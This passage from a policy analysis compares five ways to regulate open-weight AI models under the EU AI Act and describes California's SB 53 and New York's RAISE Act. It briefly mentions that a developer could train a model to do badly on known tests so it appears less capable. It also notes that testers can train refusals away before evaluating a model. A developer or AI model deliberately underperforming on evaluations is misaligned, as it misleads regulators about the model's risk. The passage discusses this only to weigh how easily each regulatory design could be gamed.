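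The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to match the most advanced models, and whether Kimi K3 does so depends on the ability tested. It fell well short of them on exploit-writing but came very close on office and professional work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3, reports that the model ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one benchmark of office and professional work and second only to Claude Fable 5 on another. An official who relied on benchmarks of this kind would find high-impact capabilities where the evidence of danger is weak.

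Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 would probably qualify, but Kimi K3's might not, because a developer can change its terms between models, as Mistral did.

Outsiders can judge **Muse Spark Open** only on its licence. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to others through an API. That requirement disqualifies the licence under the Commission's guidelines. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives the parameter counts but not the number of training tokens, which outsiders would also need to estimate training compute.

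The evidence on its risk is equally limited. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails. That doesn't show what the model can do after someone removes the training. Meta's "high risk" rating for Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards is a good reason to test the open version, but it doesn't measure how much risk the open version adds.

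### Five ways to combine the tests

A combined design can require too much of a provider, either documents that contain no new information or safety work on a model that can do little harm. It can also exempt a provider from work that officials or the public need. The table compares five designs on these two errors, their running costs and how easily a developer could game each design.

| Design | Wrongly burdened | Wrongly relieved | Cost of administration | Ease of gaming |
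|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence test with a systemic-risk cut-off | Well-documented models just above the line | Strong models trained with little compute; developers who disclose little | Low | Moderate |
| Openness decides documents, risk decides safety duties | Few | Depends on how officials measure risk | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Compute filter, then evaluation | Few, once tested | Few, if the filter is low enough | High | Fairly hard |
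| Relief that grows with openness | Few | Dangerous but well-documented models, unless safety rules are separate | Moderate | Easy if every disclosure counts equally |
| Staged release as a condition | Small developers who cannot host | Models that nobody tests during the stage | Moderate | Easy unless testing is compulsory |

**The present Act**, the first design, is easy to administer because officials need only a licence, some published files and a compute figure. It handles K2-Horizon well, since the K2 Team has documented almost everything and its models are far below the compute threshold. But Mistral Large 3 gets the same relief, although the European Open Source AI Index found no information on its training data.

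Developers can meet the licence part only by giving people real rights, as lawmakers wanted, but they can choose which models to do this for. Meta put Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, as TechCentral.ie reports, but kept hosting restrictions on Muse Spark Open. The compute part is easier to exploit because a developer near the threshold can choose the more favourable of two plausible estimates.

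The second design would use openness only to determine which providers must write documentation, and risk only to determine which must take safety precautions. The first rule follows the reasoning in recital 102, and the second is close to Amodei's call for compulsory safety tests.

The practical difference from today's law is narrow. An open model above the systemic-risk line would still have safety duties, but its provider would keep the relief from paperwork. This would help a university whose next model crossed 10^25 FLOP, and it would make DeepSeek's 3% matter less. The risk is that the AI Office would lose technical information about models it has to supervise. Lawmakers could avoid this by still requiring the technical file for the office when a model is above the line, and waiving only the documents for downstream firms, for which published weights are a good substitute.

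Heim and Koessler propose using **compute as a filter**, then evaluating the models it picks out. At 10^25 FLOP, the filter would probably pick out Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 but miss GLM-5.3-Flash. A threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would include DeepSeek-V3 and the flagship of K2-Horizon, as well as GLM-5.3-Flash if it was trained on more than about 19 trillion tokens. Inclusion wouldn't burden K2-Horizon's developer much if crossing the threshold only meant a short set of tests.

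A model may score low on these tests because it refuses the tasks rather than because it can't do them. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, far below Mistral Large 4. Mistral says the two models refused the task, and Artificial Analysis also notes that both declined some tasks. An official who took the scores at face value would conclude that two of the most advanced models in the world posed no cybersecurity risk. For open models, testers can first train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this takes skilled staff and makes the design the most expensive of the five.

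Gaming is harder here because the weights are public. A developer might train a model to do badly on known tests, but any outside researcher can retest it with different ones. The filter still depends on the developer reporting compute honestly.

**Relief that grows with openness** builds on the work of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who argue for grading openness rather than judging it with a single yes or no. They did not set out a schedule of legal duties. In one simple version, a provider could answer any question in the technical file by linking to a public document, and would have to write only the remaining answers.

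On that basis, the K2 Team would have very little to write, because it has released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. DeepSeek would have a moderate amount to add. Its report gives the architecture, token count and training settings, which help with the technical file, but describes the data only in broad categories such as web pages, code and mathematics. Mistral would have to write much more for Large 3, because its licence would not count as an answer to questions about data or training.

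This would also solve a problem with the compute rule. Someone with the K2 Team's logs can check how long each run took and compare that with the claimed number of tokens, but Mistral's total can only be guessed. The K2 Team also benefits from the Commission's exemption for public synthetic data, because K2-Horizon's training data included about 10 trillion tokens written by other models. If the team had kept those tokens private, and a model using 100 billion parameters per token had written them, the team would have had to count up to another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

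A points system with equal credit for every disclosure would be easier to game than a list of answered questions, because a developer could withhold its data and make up the points with other disclosures. Under either system, a fully documented model could still be dangerous. K2-Horizon comes with its reinforcement learning software, which helps researchers but could also help someone train a model for a harmful purpose. Lawmakers could sensibly use graded relief to excuse developers from writing documents, but not from testing for danger.

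**Staged release** means offering a model to a limited group, or through a monitored service, before publishing its weights. EU guidance already suggests staged access and vetted use as ways to reduce systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. The article also says the Act recognises that release strategies and removable safeguards affect risk. Making staged release a condition of relief would go further.

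Mistral Large 4 shows how it could work. On 6 October, Mistral offered a preview through its own service, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests. Journal du Net reports that Mistral also planned a second, private service for selected security companies and public authorities to examine the model's hacking ability more closely. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, so outsiders had 23 days to test the model before anyone could download it, about twice as long as Moonshot AI planned for Kimi K3. The results Artificial Analysis published in that time make up much of the public evidence on what the model adds.

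The main weakness is that Mistral kept training the model during the preview, so the testers did not have the version the public later downloaded. A rule would have to require someone to test the final weights, because a developer could otherwise wait three weeks and publish without having learned anything. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice, TechCentral.ie reports, so a condition written only into the code would not bind Meta.

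Staging would be hardest on non-profits. A preview requires servers and monitoring, which a company that sells access to its models already has but a university may not. A compulsory preview of a small model that is plainly weaker than dozens of existing ones would cost money and reveal almost nothing, so requiring one makes sense only after another test has identified a model as potentially dangerous.

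### What California and New York do

Two American states regulate advanced models by compute and company size, regardless of licence. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report before they release such a model and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

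New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the legislature first passed it in June 2025, amendments brought its definitions close to California's, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The June 2025 version also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. That would have dealt with a gap in the EU's method, which leaves out the compute used to train the original model.

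Neither law exempts open-weight models. In California, deploying a model includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights. The laws have no equivalent of the EU's relief, so a developer gains nothing under them by changing its licence. This approach resembles the risk half of the second design, but uses compute and revenue instead of measuring risk directly.

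None of the five releases is likely to reach 10^26. To do so, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens and Mistral Large 4 more than 300 trillion. The state laws therefore wrongly burden very few open developers, but they also leave out Kimi K3, the release in the table with the best evidence of added risk. The laws are easy to administer because company accounts show revenue, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a large company to avoid the laws through a small subsidiary.

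A revenue test would be better for deciding who gets relief from the EU's paperwork than who gets relief from its safety duties. It could keep a multinational such as Meta from claiming relief meant for developers with few resources, and it could protect a university that trains a large model. But a small company can publish a dangerous model, and its revenue doesn't affect what other people can do with the weights.

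California's law also contains a limited form of the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a public website, but not to a rival's open model. This prevents a reckless release from lowering the standard for later ones, but it also gives developers no credit when an equally capable model is already free to download.
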